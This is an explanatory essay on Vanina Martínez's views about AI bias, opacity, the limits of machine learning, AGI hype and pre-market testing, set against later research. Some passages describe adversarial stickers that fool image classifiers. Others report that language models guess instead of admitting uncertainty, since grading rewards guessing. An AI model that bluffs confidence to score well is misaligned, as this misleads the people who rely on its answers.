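# Vanina Martínez on responsible AI, bias and the risks of AI

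## Who Vanina Martínez is and where she has stated her views

María Vanina Martínez is an Argentine computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona, part of Spain's national research council. Her field is knowledge representation, the study of how to write facts and rules in a form a computer can reason with. Since about 2018 she has also addressed a wider public on AI's effects on society, and in October 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. She has argued that AI is never neutral, that people overrate what it can do, that AI systems should pass strict tests before they reach the market, and that machines can do harm without being very intelligent.

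### Career

The author's note in Lazzarini, Quilici and colleagues (2022), *Inteligencia artificial y política*, a book from the training institute of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, gives the fullest account of Martínez's Argentine years. She earned her doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park, then did postdoctoral work at Oxford on knowledge representation and databases. By 2022 she was a researcher at CONICET, the Argentine research council, and a professor in the computing department of the University of Buenos Aires. She also coordinated the data science and AI programme of the Fundación Sadosky, a foundation that links computing research with Argentine industry. From 2020 she sat on the science ministry's national ethics committee. In 2018 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named her one of ten promising researchers in AI.

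She moved to Barcelona some time between that note and October 2023, but institutional pages differ on the post she held there. On 26 October 2023 the United Nations, in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), listed her as a "Ramon and Cajal Fellow", meaning she held a fixed-term Spanish research contract. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, says in the biography it published with *Responsible by Design* (2025), a guidance report on military AI, that she has been a tenured scientist since 2023. She may have got the permanent post in the last weeks of that year, the UN may have printed an old title, or HCSS may have mistaken the year she arrived for the year she got tenure.

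A later UN page, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, also gives Martínez's title as fellow, but the page was updated inconsistently. Its list of members calls the Spanish co-chair, Carme Artigas, a former secretary of state, while her biography on the same page describes her as still in office. Martínez's own page at the institute, *Maria Vanina Martinez*, confirms that she has a tenured post in the department of Logic and Reasoning but gives no start date. She was therefore in Barcelona by October 2023 and has since held a permanent position, though the exact date of the change is unclear.

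Second-hand accounts are even less precise. In Porta, Scasserra and Sforzin (2023), *Debates globales en Inteligencia Artificial y el rol de Argentina*, the economist Sofía Scasserra says that the UN chose Martínez to represent Argentina among 34 experts. But the UN's list has 39 names, and the advisory body's members took part in a personal capacity, according to its final report, *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad* (2024).

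Her biographies also differ in how they describe her research. The 2022 author's note lists only technical topics, namely how a store of knowledge should change as new information comes in and how to handle inconsistency and uncertainty. Martínez's Barcelona page and her HCSS biography add the ethical and social impact of AI systems. This is slight evidence, since author's notes are short and editors trim them, but it fits the rest of her career. She had addressed these issues in Buenos Aires through committee work and public speaking, and they became part of her declared research in Barcelona.

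### Her public statements, by date

She appears as Vanina Martínez in newspapers, Maria Vanina Martinez on her papers and Maria Vanina Martinez Posse in UN listings, so her statements are easy to miss. Most of what follows is based on four of them, from about 2018 to 2022.

The earliest is Martínez and Rodríguez's article against autonomous weapons, *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos* ("AI, the new arms race and the role of scientists"). It is undated, but they refer to the seven AI principles that Google published in June 2018, so they finished it no earlier than that. They probably did not finish it much later, because they treat the Cambridge Analytica scandal of that spring as recent. They seem to have written it for a campaign event, since they call it a "presentation" and it closes with a note on the "organisers", SEHLAC (a Latin American network on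 armed violence) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ricardo Rodríguez, a colleague in Martínez's department, had been a chair of the 2015 AI conference in Buenos Aires where thousands of researchers signed an open letter against such weapons. The article is good evidence of positions Martínez was ready to sign, but weaker evidence of her own emphasis, because it does not show which of the two wrote what.

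In late February 2020 the same campaign held its second global meeting in Buenos Aires. Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020), a story on a regional news site that seems to come from the national agency Télam, quotes two full sentences and a few shorter phrases from Martínez. She dismisses the comparison with the film *Terminator*, says that conscious machines with goals of their own will never exist, and points out that anyone can use freely available code to build a weapon. These quotations are valuable because, unlike the joint article, they are hers alone. But a reporter chose these few lines and left out the questions, on a day when the aim was to win support for a ban, so they are weak evidence of how carefully she meant "never".

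"Desmitificando la Inteligencia Artificial" ("Demystifying Artificial Intelligence"), a joint chapter for Argentina's national academies, followed in 2021. As with the weapons article, her signature shows that she agreed with the chapter as a whole, but no single sentence can be attributed to her specifically.

Her longest statement in her own voice is "Desarrollo científico, inteligencia artificial y política" ("Scientific development, artificial intelligence and politics"), a sixteen-page chapter in the Chamber of Deputies' book. She is its only named author, and the book makes each author solely responsible for their opinions. According to a footnote, the chapter grew out of a series of interviews with her. The published text omits the questions and presents her answers as an essay under five or six headings. The wording is probably close to what she said, because it keeps some features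 of speech. She switches to English for "skills" and "gap", and at one point mimics a developer who is pleased that the system works as he wanted. The interviewers, who were preparing a book for legislators, may have influenced the order and emphasis of the topics as much as she did.

Martínez says a draft data protection law is about to appear, and in the preface a Chamber official counts almost three years since December 2019. These details place the interviews and the work on the book in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. When Martínez describes the AI "that we have today", she means recommendation systems, image recognition and voice assistants. Her chapter is a baseline for judging whether her views later changed.

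The record is thin. Martínez wrote none of the four texts alone. Two are joint, and in the other two someone else selected or arranged her words. All four predate ChatGPT. The later UN reports list her with several dozen other people, and wording that so many members could agree on is a poor guide to any one member's views.

### Why she speaks to politicians at all

Martínez opens the 2022 chapter by explaining that the exercise is difficult because people in science and politics speak different languages, and nobody yet reliably mediates between them. When a computer scientist uses a word with a formal definition and a theorem behind it, the same word may mean nothing to a political scientist or bring in a whole set of other assumptions. She says this can be fruitful but also causes serious confusion.

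Martínez prefers having people whose job is to translate between politicians and programmers over the usual remedies of teaching politicians some AI or programmers some politics. Because the gap between the two groups is so wide, she wants a chain of translators. Her model is the UN's disarmament research institute, where specialists from varied backgrounds explain the politics to scientists and the technology to diplomats, then talk to each other and produce a document that both groups can read with some effort. She sees data scientists as translators too, since anyone who analyses biological data must know what the data mean in biology. She thinks courses of two or three months have diminished that role.

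Martínez cites Argentina as a partial success. The agency in charge of the draft data protection law spent six months meeting universities, companies and civil organisations. It tried to reconcile their concerns in a law based on general principles, so that the law would still apply as technology changed. Martínez approves of this work but calls it isolated and a little frantic. Officials who want to use data still do not know which laws apply, and they have no training in assessing the technology critically.

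Martínez only partly addresses the fact that translators have interests of their own. She warns that the international bodies that help Latin American countries plan for AI, among them the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank, always bring their own agenda, and that this may explain why some countries develop AI in one industry and not in another. But she does not ask whether the UN institute she admires, or scientists, have agendas too. In an earlier article calling for a treaty, she and Rodríguez wrote that the scientist's main role is to clarify what the technology can do, in order to counter both those who play down the danger and those who despair. A scientist can explain and campaign in the same text, but the reader then has to separate the two.

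### Two ways to build an intelligent system

As part of that clarifying work, Martínez explains in plain terms what AI is. In the 2022 chapter, she divides the field into two large branches and adds that scientists will probably never agree on a classification.

The older approach is knowledge-based AI, also called symbolic AI. Its starting assumption is that people can describe intelligent behaviour as a set of rules, in a language that a computer can process. The computer needs a model of the part of reality that bears on its task, which Martínez calls a "mini world", and her example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The machine has no use for football or for Lionel Messi. It does need to know how many rooms there are, how large they are and where they lie, how to get from one to another, what counts as clean, which actions it can take, and how each action changes the world. Reduced to two rooms,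 such a model could look like this:

- Facts: the vacuum cleaner is in the kitchen; a door joins the kitchen to the hall; the hall is dirty.
- Action "move": possible if a door joins the present room to another one; afterwards the machine is in the other room.
- Action "clean": possible if the present room is dirty; afterwards it is not.
- Goal: no room is dirty.

A second component, the reasoning mechanism, works out what to do. It first checks "clean", which does not apply because the facts don't include a dirty kitchen. It then checks "move", which applies and puts the machine in the hall. "Clean" applies there, and carrying it out achieves the goal. Everything specific to the task, such as rooms and dirt, is in the knowledge and not in the mechanism. Martínez says the same algorithm also works with the rules of chess or what a self-driving car has to know.

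The example also gives an idea of her own research. Suppose a sensor reports that the hall is clean while it is still recorded as dirty in the machine's stored facts. Both statements cannot be true, so the machine needs a principled way to decide which to give up and what it may still conclude in the meantime. Large databases constantly have the same problem.

The other branch is data-based AI, and its main technique is machine learning. The system searches a large body of data for patterns that are statistically stronger than others and uses them as its rules, instead of rules written by people. Martínez does not apply the vacuum cleaner example to this branch, but it can easily be extended. Engineers would record thousands of cleaning runs, and the system might find that the floor by the front door is usually dirty in the evening and go there first, without having a human concept of "door"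 or "evening". Developers show the system one part of the world in training, check whether the patterns make sense, and then deploy it. In her summary, data-based AI goes up from observations to behaviour, while knowledge-based AI goes down from human knowledge to action in the world.

Martínez has spent her career in the first branch, which is relevant to her criticism of the second. She does not want one to replace the other. She is most interested in combining them so that each contributes to the other.

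She uses the vacuum cleaner again to show how the meaning of "intelligent" shifts. Before such machines were on sale, people would have credited one with some intelligence, but now they see it as an appliance. Many algorithms that were at the front of AI research fifty or sixty years ago have also become ordinary software. She concludes that in a sense all of computer science is AI, which she admits is debatable and which is hard to reconcile with her statement a page earlier that AI is one branch of computer science among several. Even so, a law that covers "AI" has to define it, and the definition may wrongly exclude simple programs that automate decisions about people.

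Four more terms recur in the debates she takes part in. Generative AI means models such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content; they belong to the data-based branch, and she does not discuss them in 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities; she mentions it in the chapter only to keep it out of political discussion. Opacity, or the "black box" problem, means that the people affected by a system's decision cannot inspect or understand the reasons for it. Algorithmic bias is a systematic error or skew in a system's results that disadvantages some groups. At the end of an earlier article about weapons, Martínez and Rodríguez named opacity and algorithmic bias as the most urgent limitations of current systems.

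## Why she says AI is never neutral, and whom bias harms

In her 2022 chapter for Lazzarini and colleagues, Martínez argues that AI is not neutral on any interpretation, and that the most important bias of all is the wish to believe it is. She is responding to public officials who, she says, treat technology as a neutral tool that people only have to learn to use, and assume that an automated process must be better than a manual one. She gives four reasons why AI is not neutral, some much stronger than others.

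### From human minds to recorded data

Martínez says AI aims to reproduce or improve on human intelligence. In her view, every intelligent agent has goals and biases, some tied to feelings. People are not neutral when they make decisions, so a machine modeled on them cannot be neutral either. She applies this to AI since its beginnings, which includes systems with hand-written rules as well as machine learning.

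This is the weakest of the four reasons. A machine can copy one human ability without copying the rest of the person. Martínez herself counts arithmetic as intelligent behaviour, and a calculator adds without preferring one total to another. She nearly sees this difficulty, because she leaves open which parts of intelligence have nothing to do with knowledge, reasoning and data. But somebody still has to give the machine an aim. A person decided what counts as clean for her robot vacuum cleaner, even though it has no wishes of its own.

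Martínez's next reason is better. Whoever designs a product makes choices, and those choices depend on the designer's history, schooling and career. She thinks most of the technology people consume probably comes from white men aged 35 to 40 in the northern hemisphere, but she gives no source. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos* (Ferrante, 2021), an essay by an Argentine machine-learning researcher, supports part of this with figures. Women wrote 18% of the papers at the main AI conferences, and they made up 15% of the AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, according to a 2019 report. Those figures are old and cover only gender. "White" is the most doubtful part of her description, given how many engineers from India and China work in the field.

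To show how a designer's identity can affect a product, Ferrante tells the story of Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a mirror that was supposed to follow the movements of her face. The software did not detect her until she put on a white mask. Ferrante concludes that a team without varied members may never notice such a fault. This claim is narrower than Martínez's and easier to defend, because a team of white men could have tried the software on dark-skinned faces but were less likely to think of it.

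Martínez gives the example of a personal assistant. It behaves as its designer expects and, worse in her view, it is designed for a user who behaves as the designer imagined. Language is the first serious problem, followed by many cultural matters that the assistant cannot interpret correctly. If an assistant is built around the Spanish of Madrid, an Argentine who calls a refrigerator a "heladera" may get no help. Even when nobody is refused a loan or a job, such an assistant harms people by working worse for them than for others, and they may never learn that it works better elsewhere.

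Her third reason concerns web data. Researchers can use statistics to draw conclusions about a population from a sample only if the sample covers the population in a known way. Normally someone collects data for a specific experiment, but web data are left over from other activities. Martínez points out that they do not represent the world, Argentines, or even the inhabitants of Buenos Aires province, because not everyone is online and not every opinion appears on Twitter.

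Ferrante uses a simple example to show how such a gap leads to errors. Suppose that engineers train a system to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white. Because colour separates the two perfectly, the system relies on it and labels the first white dog it is shown as a cat. Something similar happened with ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that researchers around the world have used to train image recognition systems. More than 45% of the pictures came from the United States. Systems trained on it labelled a Western bride in white as "bride" and "wedding", but an Indian bride in traditional dress as "performance art" or "costume". This premise of Martínez's is well supported, though an unrepresentative sample causes harm only where the missing people differ in a way that matters to the task.

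The last reason would hold even if everyone were online. She compares records of human decisions to a mirror, and they carry the prejudices of the people who made the decisions. They also leave out the reasoning behind each result. A file may show that a bank refused a loan without showing whether the applicant lacked a payslip or the clerk disliked the neighbourhood. A system trained on thousands of such files learns only from what was recorded.

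Martínez does not name a group that has suffered in this way, but Ferrante gives two examples. In the first, a credit card company gave a woman a limit of almost half her husband's, although the couple had similar incomes, spending and debts. Ferrante suspects that the training data reflected the pay gap between men and women. If so, the system judged her by the average woman's income instead of her own. In the second, Google Translate had to choose a gender when translating "nurse" and "doctor" into Spanish, and it made the nurse female and the doctor male. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in the training texts are women. A system designed to be right as often as possible will then write "enfermera" every time, so its translations will include no male nurses and be more skewed than the texts it learned from.

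### Not neutral and unfair are different charges

All four premises lead to the conclusion that AI is not neutral, but it does not follow that AI is unfair. Engineers who build a system to predict forest fires have to decide how many false alarms they will accept for each fire they catch. If they accept many, the system is not neutral, because it favors false alarms over missed fires, but this is unfair to nobody. A system is unfair when it puts a group at a disadvantage without a good reason, and someone has to measure its results for each group to find that out.

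The claim that AI is "never neutral" is therefore close to true by definition, and it reveals little about any particular system. It is useful as a reply to an official who thinks automation settles whether a system is neutral, because the official then has to explain what the system is meant to achieve and who chose that goal.

Ferrante gives a stronger argument that AI is never neutral than any of Martínez's four. Researchers have several exact definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible. Suppose a bank can predict perfectly who will repay a loan, and that 80 of 100 applicants would repay in one district and 60 of 100 in another. If the bank lends to everyone who would repay, it approves 80% of applicants in the first district and 60% in the second. If it approves 70 in each, the rates are equal, but it turns away ten people in the first district who would have repaid and lends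 to ten in the second who will not. Better data cannot remove this conflict, because the bank already knows who will repay, so a person has to choose which definition to use.

Engineers also cannot avoid the choice by hiding gender or ethnic group from the system. As Ferrante explains, other variables correlate with the hidden one, and machine learning is good at finding such correlations.

### The left-handers who seemed to die young

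Martínez and Rodríguez illustrate data bias with a study that involved no AI. In 1991 the psychologists Diane Halpern and Stanley Coren reported that left-handed people died about nine years earlier than right-handed people. They sent 2,000 questionnaires to the families of people who had died in two Californian counties, as the fact-checking site Snopes describes, and got 987 usable cases. The average age at death was 66 for left-handers and 75 for right-handers, according to *Sinister Statistics* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

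Halpern and Coren mainly blamed accidents in a world built by right-handers. Their longer review, *Left-handedness* (1991), also considered stress at birth and immune system defects. They took the small number of left-handers among the very old as a sign that the others had died.

But schools in the early twentieth century forced many left-handed children to use their right hand, and later schools mostly stopped. In an invented example, 1,000 people died in 1990. Of these, 800 were born in 1910 and died at 80, and only 3% of them counted as left-handed. The other 200 were born in 1940 and died at 50, and 12% of them were left-handed. Within each group, handedness had no effect on the risk of death.

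| Year of birth | Age at death | Left-handed deaths | Right-handed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 80 | 24 | 776 |
| 1940 | 50 | 24 | 176 |
| Average age at death | | 65 | 74.5 |

Half of the left-handers in the table are in the young group, compared with fewer than a fifth of the right-handers, and this difference alone produces a gap of nine and a half years.

Lavista Ferres, Nasir and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling to explore and challenge inherent assumptions when cultural norms have changed*, did the same with American births from 1900 to 1988, real mortality tables and estimates of how many people in each birth year reported being left-handed. They assumed that handedness had no effect on mortality, then drew 1,000 random samples of 987 deaths. Left-handers still died 9.3 years earlier on average, with a 95% range of 4.3 to 14.4 years. When they held the share of left-handers constant,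 the gap shrank to 0.02 years. Their handedness figures come from readers of *National Geographic*, who were not typical Americans, so the close match with the original nine years is partly luck. A British team avoided the distortion from changing rates of left-handedness by following 6,049 living people for nine years. They found that handedness made no significant difference to who died, Deseret News reported in *Researchers doubt lefties die young*.

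The mistake was to treat the 987 cases as a fair sample of people. They may have been a fair sample of deaths, so Martínez and Rodríguez are not quite right to say that the sample was biased. They also do not mention that the psychologist Chris McManus used the comparison with 120 cigarettes a day in a BBC article, preserved by News Sniffer, to show how implausible the finding was.

The correction makes the example more useful to them. They worry about users who lack the training to supply unbiased data, but here trained researchers drew the wrong conclusion from records that may all have been accurate. The records also fit Martínez's later remark about missing reasoning, because a questionnaire that records someone as right-handed does not record that a teacher tied down their left hand.

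They ask what would happen if an insurer used the finding to set its prices. Ignoring interest and costs, an insurer that expects a 40-year-old to die at 75 needs 35 yearly premiums of about 2,860 pesos to cover a payout of 100,000 pesos at death. If it expects a left-hander to die at 66, it has only 26 years to collect the money and charges about 3,850 pesos a year. The left-hander pays some 35% more each year for a risk that does not exist. Which group a bias harms can depend on the product. With a pension for life, the same error would favour left-handers, because the company would expect to pay them for fewer years.

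### Tired judges and trained systems

Martínez and Rodríguez themselves raise the objection that people are biased too. They say that prisoners in the United States are much more likely to get parole right after the judge's lunch than right before it. Hunger wouldn't affect an algorithm. They add that the algorithm would be easy to program, since parole depends essentially on the risk that the prisoner will flee or offend again.

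The country is wrong, because their link leads to a study of Israeli parole boards, which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published in 2011. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at its end, and returned to about 65% after a food break. The single criterion, risk of flight, also looks misplaced, because it is mainly a question for bail, before trial.

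Other researchers soon doubted that hunger was the cause. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they do worse anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner argued from simulations that, because favourable rulings take longer, judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the drop. The effect may be real but is probably much smaller than the famous numbers.

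The parole example may contain the same kind of mistake that Martínez and Rodríguez expose in the left-hander study. In that study, the people who died young and those who died old came from different generations. Martínez and Rodríguez overlook the possibility that the prisoners heard before lunch also had different cases from those heard after it.

Their reply to the objection does not depend on the lunch effect. They say American courts already use a "black box" for these decisions, and that it reproduces the biases in the historical data its makers trained it on. This argument is sound as an account of how the bias arises, but they neither name the system nor give figures to measure the bias. A hungry judge harms whoever happens to come up before the break, whereas a system that has learned from harsh past treatment of one group harms that group in every session and in every court that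 buys it.

This does not show that the judge is fairer. Judges and police officers were responsible for the harsh past treatment, and many of them are still in their posts. To find out which is fairer, researchers would have to compare judges and software on the same cases, and a finding about Israeli judges and a claim about American software do not provide that comparison. Martínez and Rodríguez are right to say only that there seems to be no conclusive answer to whether justice could be truly blind.

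### Why publishing the code is not enough

A prisoner who suspects the system of bias will struggle to find out how it reaches its decisions. Martínez and Rodríguez say that current algorithms are not designed to explain their decisions, so people who use an application can hardly dispute how it uses their preferences or orders what it shows them.

People often demand that companies publish the algorithm and details of its training data. The two authors do not think this solves the problem, because many of these tools are too complex and have too many parameters for anyone to examine closely. In a system of written rules, the reason for a refusal may be a line that a lawyer can read, such as a rule to refuse anyone whose income is below a certain sum. In a trained neural network, the program mostly tells the computer how to multiply and add numbers. What the network has learned is stored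 in millions or billions of those numbers, and none of them has a label such as "income", so a rejected applicant could have a full copy of the network and still not know why they were refused.

They are right about the applicant, but they undervalue publication. Because ImageNet was public, researchers could count how many of its pictures came from the United States. Outsiders can also find some faults without the code or data. Buolamwini and a colleague, Timnit Gebru, compared commercial face-recognition systems across skin colours and sexes, and found the worst results for dark-skinned women. Such tests reveal a pattern across many people, but not why the system decided against a particular person.

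Martínez and Rodríguez propose systems that justify their own decisions. Both work in logic-based AI, where this is natural. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows explicit rules can report that it went to the hall because the hall was dirty and a door led there, and the report gives the actual steps behind the decision. A trained model can also produce a justification, but it may be plausible and still unconnected with what decided the case. Martínez and Rodríguez do not discuss this danger, which is the main weakness of their proposal.

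An accurate explanation of a decision would not remove bias either. An insurer's system could accurately give as its reason that left-handers die nine years earlier. But the customer could then challenge that claim, and any competent statistician could help her refute it.

Recent work that Martínez helped to supervise is indirectly relevant. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, infer causes where the data show none. They wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which people recovered equally often with and without a treatment, such as 40 of 100 with a pill and 40 of 100 without it. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), and the correct rating was always 0.

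GPT-4o-Mini's ratings averaged 75.7 and were never 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 40.5, with 0 in 4.6% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's averaged 33.1, with 0 in 20.5%. Invented drugs for invented diseases got, if anything, slightly higher ratings, so the models were not merely recalling that a real medicine works.

This counts against the official's belief that a machine reads data more soberly than a person, but the evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. Carro and colleagues did not compare the models with people or ask the models to reason step by step. They also note that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would push every rating above 0. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show how current models would score.

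Above all, the experiment did not measure social bias. Psychologists have proposed that false impressions of cause contribute to prejudice and stereotypes, but no list in the test compared men with women or Argentines with Bolivians. The experiment supports Martínez's warning about trusting automated judgement, but adds no evidence for her claim about who suffers from it, which still rests on Ferrante's cases.

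## What she says AI cannot do, and why she wants it tested before release

Martínez's complaint about machine learning goes beyond skewed data. In her 2022 chapter for Lazzarini and colleagues, she says that a trained system sooner or later encounters something absent from its training, and that current systems then fail badly because "they do not know that they do not know". Where a responsible person who is lost would stop, a system that cannot detect the limits of its knowledge probably carries on, with effects nobody had thought of. She suspects that this is an obstacle of principle, perhaps an insurmountable one, rather than a small error that a bigger database would fix.

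The way image recognition usually works helps explain her worry. A typical system has a fixed list of labels, say 1,000, and divides 100% of its confidence among them. The list has no entry for "something else", so if a camera shows it a 1,001st kind of object, it still has to divide its confidence among the same 1,000 labels. Engineers can tell it to hand the case to a person whenever its top score is below, say, 90%, but this helps only if the score falls when the object isn't on the list.

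### The stop sign and the toaster

Martínez illustrates the problem with what she calls a real case from an experiment with autonomous vehicles. A car has learned to recognise a stop sign and brake. Someone puts a small sticker of a toaster on the sign, and the car does not brake because the software identifies the sign as a toaster or a work of art. She adds that a child playing nearby with a sticker could cause this by accident.

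She gives no reference, and she seems to have merged two experiments. The toaster comes from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at Google photographed a banana on a table, not a road sign or a car. The recognition system labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The stop sign example comes from Kevin Eykholt and colleagues' *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, and their software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They called one of their patterns "abstract art", which may be where Martínez's work of art comes from. The software did not control the car, so the test did not involve a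 vehicle failing to brake.

Bringing a child into the example is a more serious mistake than merging the two experiments. To make their sticker, Brown's team started with an arbitrary pattern, pasted it into many photographs at different sizes and angles, calculated which colour changes would raise the "toaster" score, made those changes and repeated the process. The finished sticker worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. A child's ordinary sticker would probably do little, and the two experiments are evidence more about sabotage than about accidents.

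*Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) would have suited her argument better. Michael Alcorn and colleagues turned computer models of familiar objects to unusual angles, and a standard recognition system mislabelled 97% of the positions. It labelled a school bus on its side as a snowplough. Buses do overturn by accident, so this kind of error can occur without anyone planning it.

Still, the banana experiment supports her main point in a way she does not mention. The system was more confident about the toaster that was not there than about the banana. A rule to stop when confidence fell below 90% would not have caught the error.

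### Adding written knowledge

Martínez proposes combining the two branches of AI. A car needs to learn from what it sees, but she says it also needs domain knowledge and some common sense that people have written down in advance, so that it can weigh alternatives when something unexpected happens. In her example, the software has no concept of a traffic sign. It recognizes some objects that call for an action and probably ignores everything else.

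A car with written knowledge could handle the same scene differently. Its stored rules would include that toasters do not stand on posts at junctions, that a red octagon on a post is normally a stop sign, and that missing a stop sign is much more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily. If the camera software identified the sign as a toaster, that would conflict with the rules, so the car would slow down and check again. Some developers already do part of this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has long given its cars detailed maps that include stop signs, so the map still shows a sign that has a sticker on it.

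Critics argue against letting AI influence political decisions because, they say, it can only repeat what is in its data or what an expert has told it. Martínez replies, without giving an example, that combining the two methods so that each feeds the other can produce behaviour that nobody programmed and for which the system had no earlier evidence.

Later results in mathematics both support and challenge her view. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined learned guesses with formal rules of proof, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six while reasoning in ordinary language, without a formal checker. Combining learning with rules does produce new results, but learned systems have got further without written rules than one would expect from her account.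 These results do not settle the question for self-driving cars, because a car cannot try a junction several times and keep the best attempt.

Written rules can also miss cases that their writers didn't foresee, such as a stop sign printed on a T-shirt or lying on the back of a lorry. Many rule-based systems treat whatever is missing from their facts as false. A robot vacuum cleaner built that way will not clean a dirty room if nobody has recorded that it is dirty, and it will not detect that the information is missing. Logicians can write systems that distinguish "false" from "unknown". This is close to Martínez's own research, so she is well placed to recommend such systems but also has a professional interest in them.

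### Whether newer models recognise their own uncertainty

Martínez wrote that, as the technology then worked, the car's software had no internal way to tell that it should look again. That claim was already too strong for language models in 2022. That July, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, large models gave probabilities that matched their accuracy, so answers they rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. Those predictions were less reliable on new kinds of question, the situation that worries Martínez.

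Later work suggests that models often have some signal that they lack the answer, but answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get nothing, a model that is only 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises its average score only when it is more than 90% sure.

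OpenAI published figures for two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their shares of right answers were almost the same, at 24% and 22%, so the newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer far more often.

For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions they should have declined, such as ones that lacked a necessary fact. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at declining, on average.

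Her warning therefore still applies, because systems still go on when they should stop. But developers have reduced the problem by changing the training, without the written knowledge she thought necessary, so her claim about what machine learning can never do has not held. Her comparison with people also depends heavily on the word "responsible", because many drivers and doctors carry on when they are lost.

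### Hype, and the claim about AGI

Martínez says accidents like the one with the stop sign often lead people to demonise the technology. She sees this as the counterpart to inflated expectations, and thinks both often come from ignorance of the science and from dazzling applications. Someone who knows that a car matches images to labels, and does not "understand" the road, will be less impressed by it at first and less frightened when a sticker makes it misread a sign.

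This explains why a public official would buy a system because it is automated, but not why people who build AI are enthusiastic about it or afraid of it. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* offers a different explanation, from three Spanish AI experts who call talk of superintelligence and extinction a smokescreen for the technology's immediate problems. On their account, informing the public better would not end the hype, because companies would still profit from it. Elsewhere in her chapter, Martínez notes that international organisations have agendas, but she does not apply the idea to the firms that sell AI.

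She also wants legislators not to muddy their debates with talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or "the singularity", the supposed moment when machines improve themselves beyond human control. She says "that is not what we are building", and adds that "we" will not build or use such things "in a not so near future" either. The last phrase is odd in Spanish too. She may mean that AGI is far off, or that it will not come even in the longer run.

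The first part was true if "we" means researchers like her, but it was wrong about the industry when she said it. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the company's mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. DeepMind has pursued general intelligence since its founding in 2010. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In October 2025, he set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

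A company can fail to reach its goal, so the forecast has to be judged separately. By late 2026 a single model can prove new theorems, write and repair software for hours, and operate a computer for its user. Even the experts in Agencia SINC's article, who dismiss talk of superintelligence, want recent hacks by language models to be called "cybercrimes" and the developers to be held legally responsible. These systems do not yet cover the full range of human abilities, and researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, so Martínez can still say that it has not arrived. But general systems came much sooner than her chapter would have led a legislator to expect.

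Her advice to keep the subject out of political debate has held up least well. Lawmakers who think only about existing products write laws that cover only those products. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Martínez saw the danger of narrow definitions, but she was worried that a law might miss simple programs, not very capable ones.

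### What a test before sale would involve

Martínez thinks responsible AI starts with scientists explaining what systems can and cannot do. Society then decides how far the technology should go. It might delegate some tasks to machines, within safety limits, but not others. In 2022 she thought this decision was already late. The weakness in this approach is that scientists can be wrong about what systems can do, as her remarks on AGI show.

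Her translators come in at the next stage. They do not have to know the latest methods, but they need scientific training and experience in the field where the system will operate. For a hiring tool, this would be someone who can turn "the system must not discriminate" into a measurement and tell a minister what the measurement leaves out.

Martínez wants the state to act because she sees no other body that could do so today. She compares AI with food and drugs. A medicine does not go straight from the laboratory to the patient, and she says AI systems should not reach the market without rigorous tests and inspections. Her demand covers only systems that automate processes society thinks people should control.

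Hiring is a good case to test, though she does not describe a test herself. A Spanish-language comic about AI from Data Responsibly describes a hiring tool that learned from a company's past employees, who were mostly men. The tool keeps recommending the same type of applicant, until the manager starts to believe this is what a suitable employee looks like.

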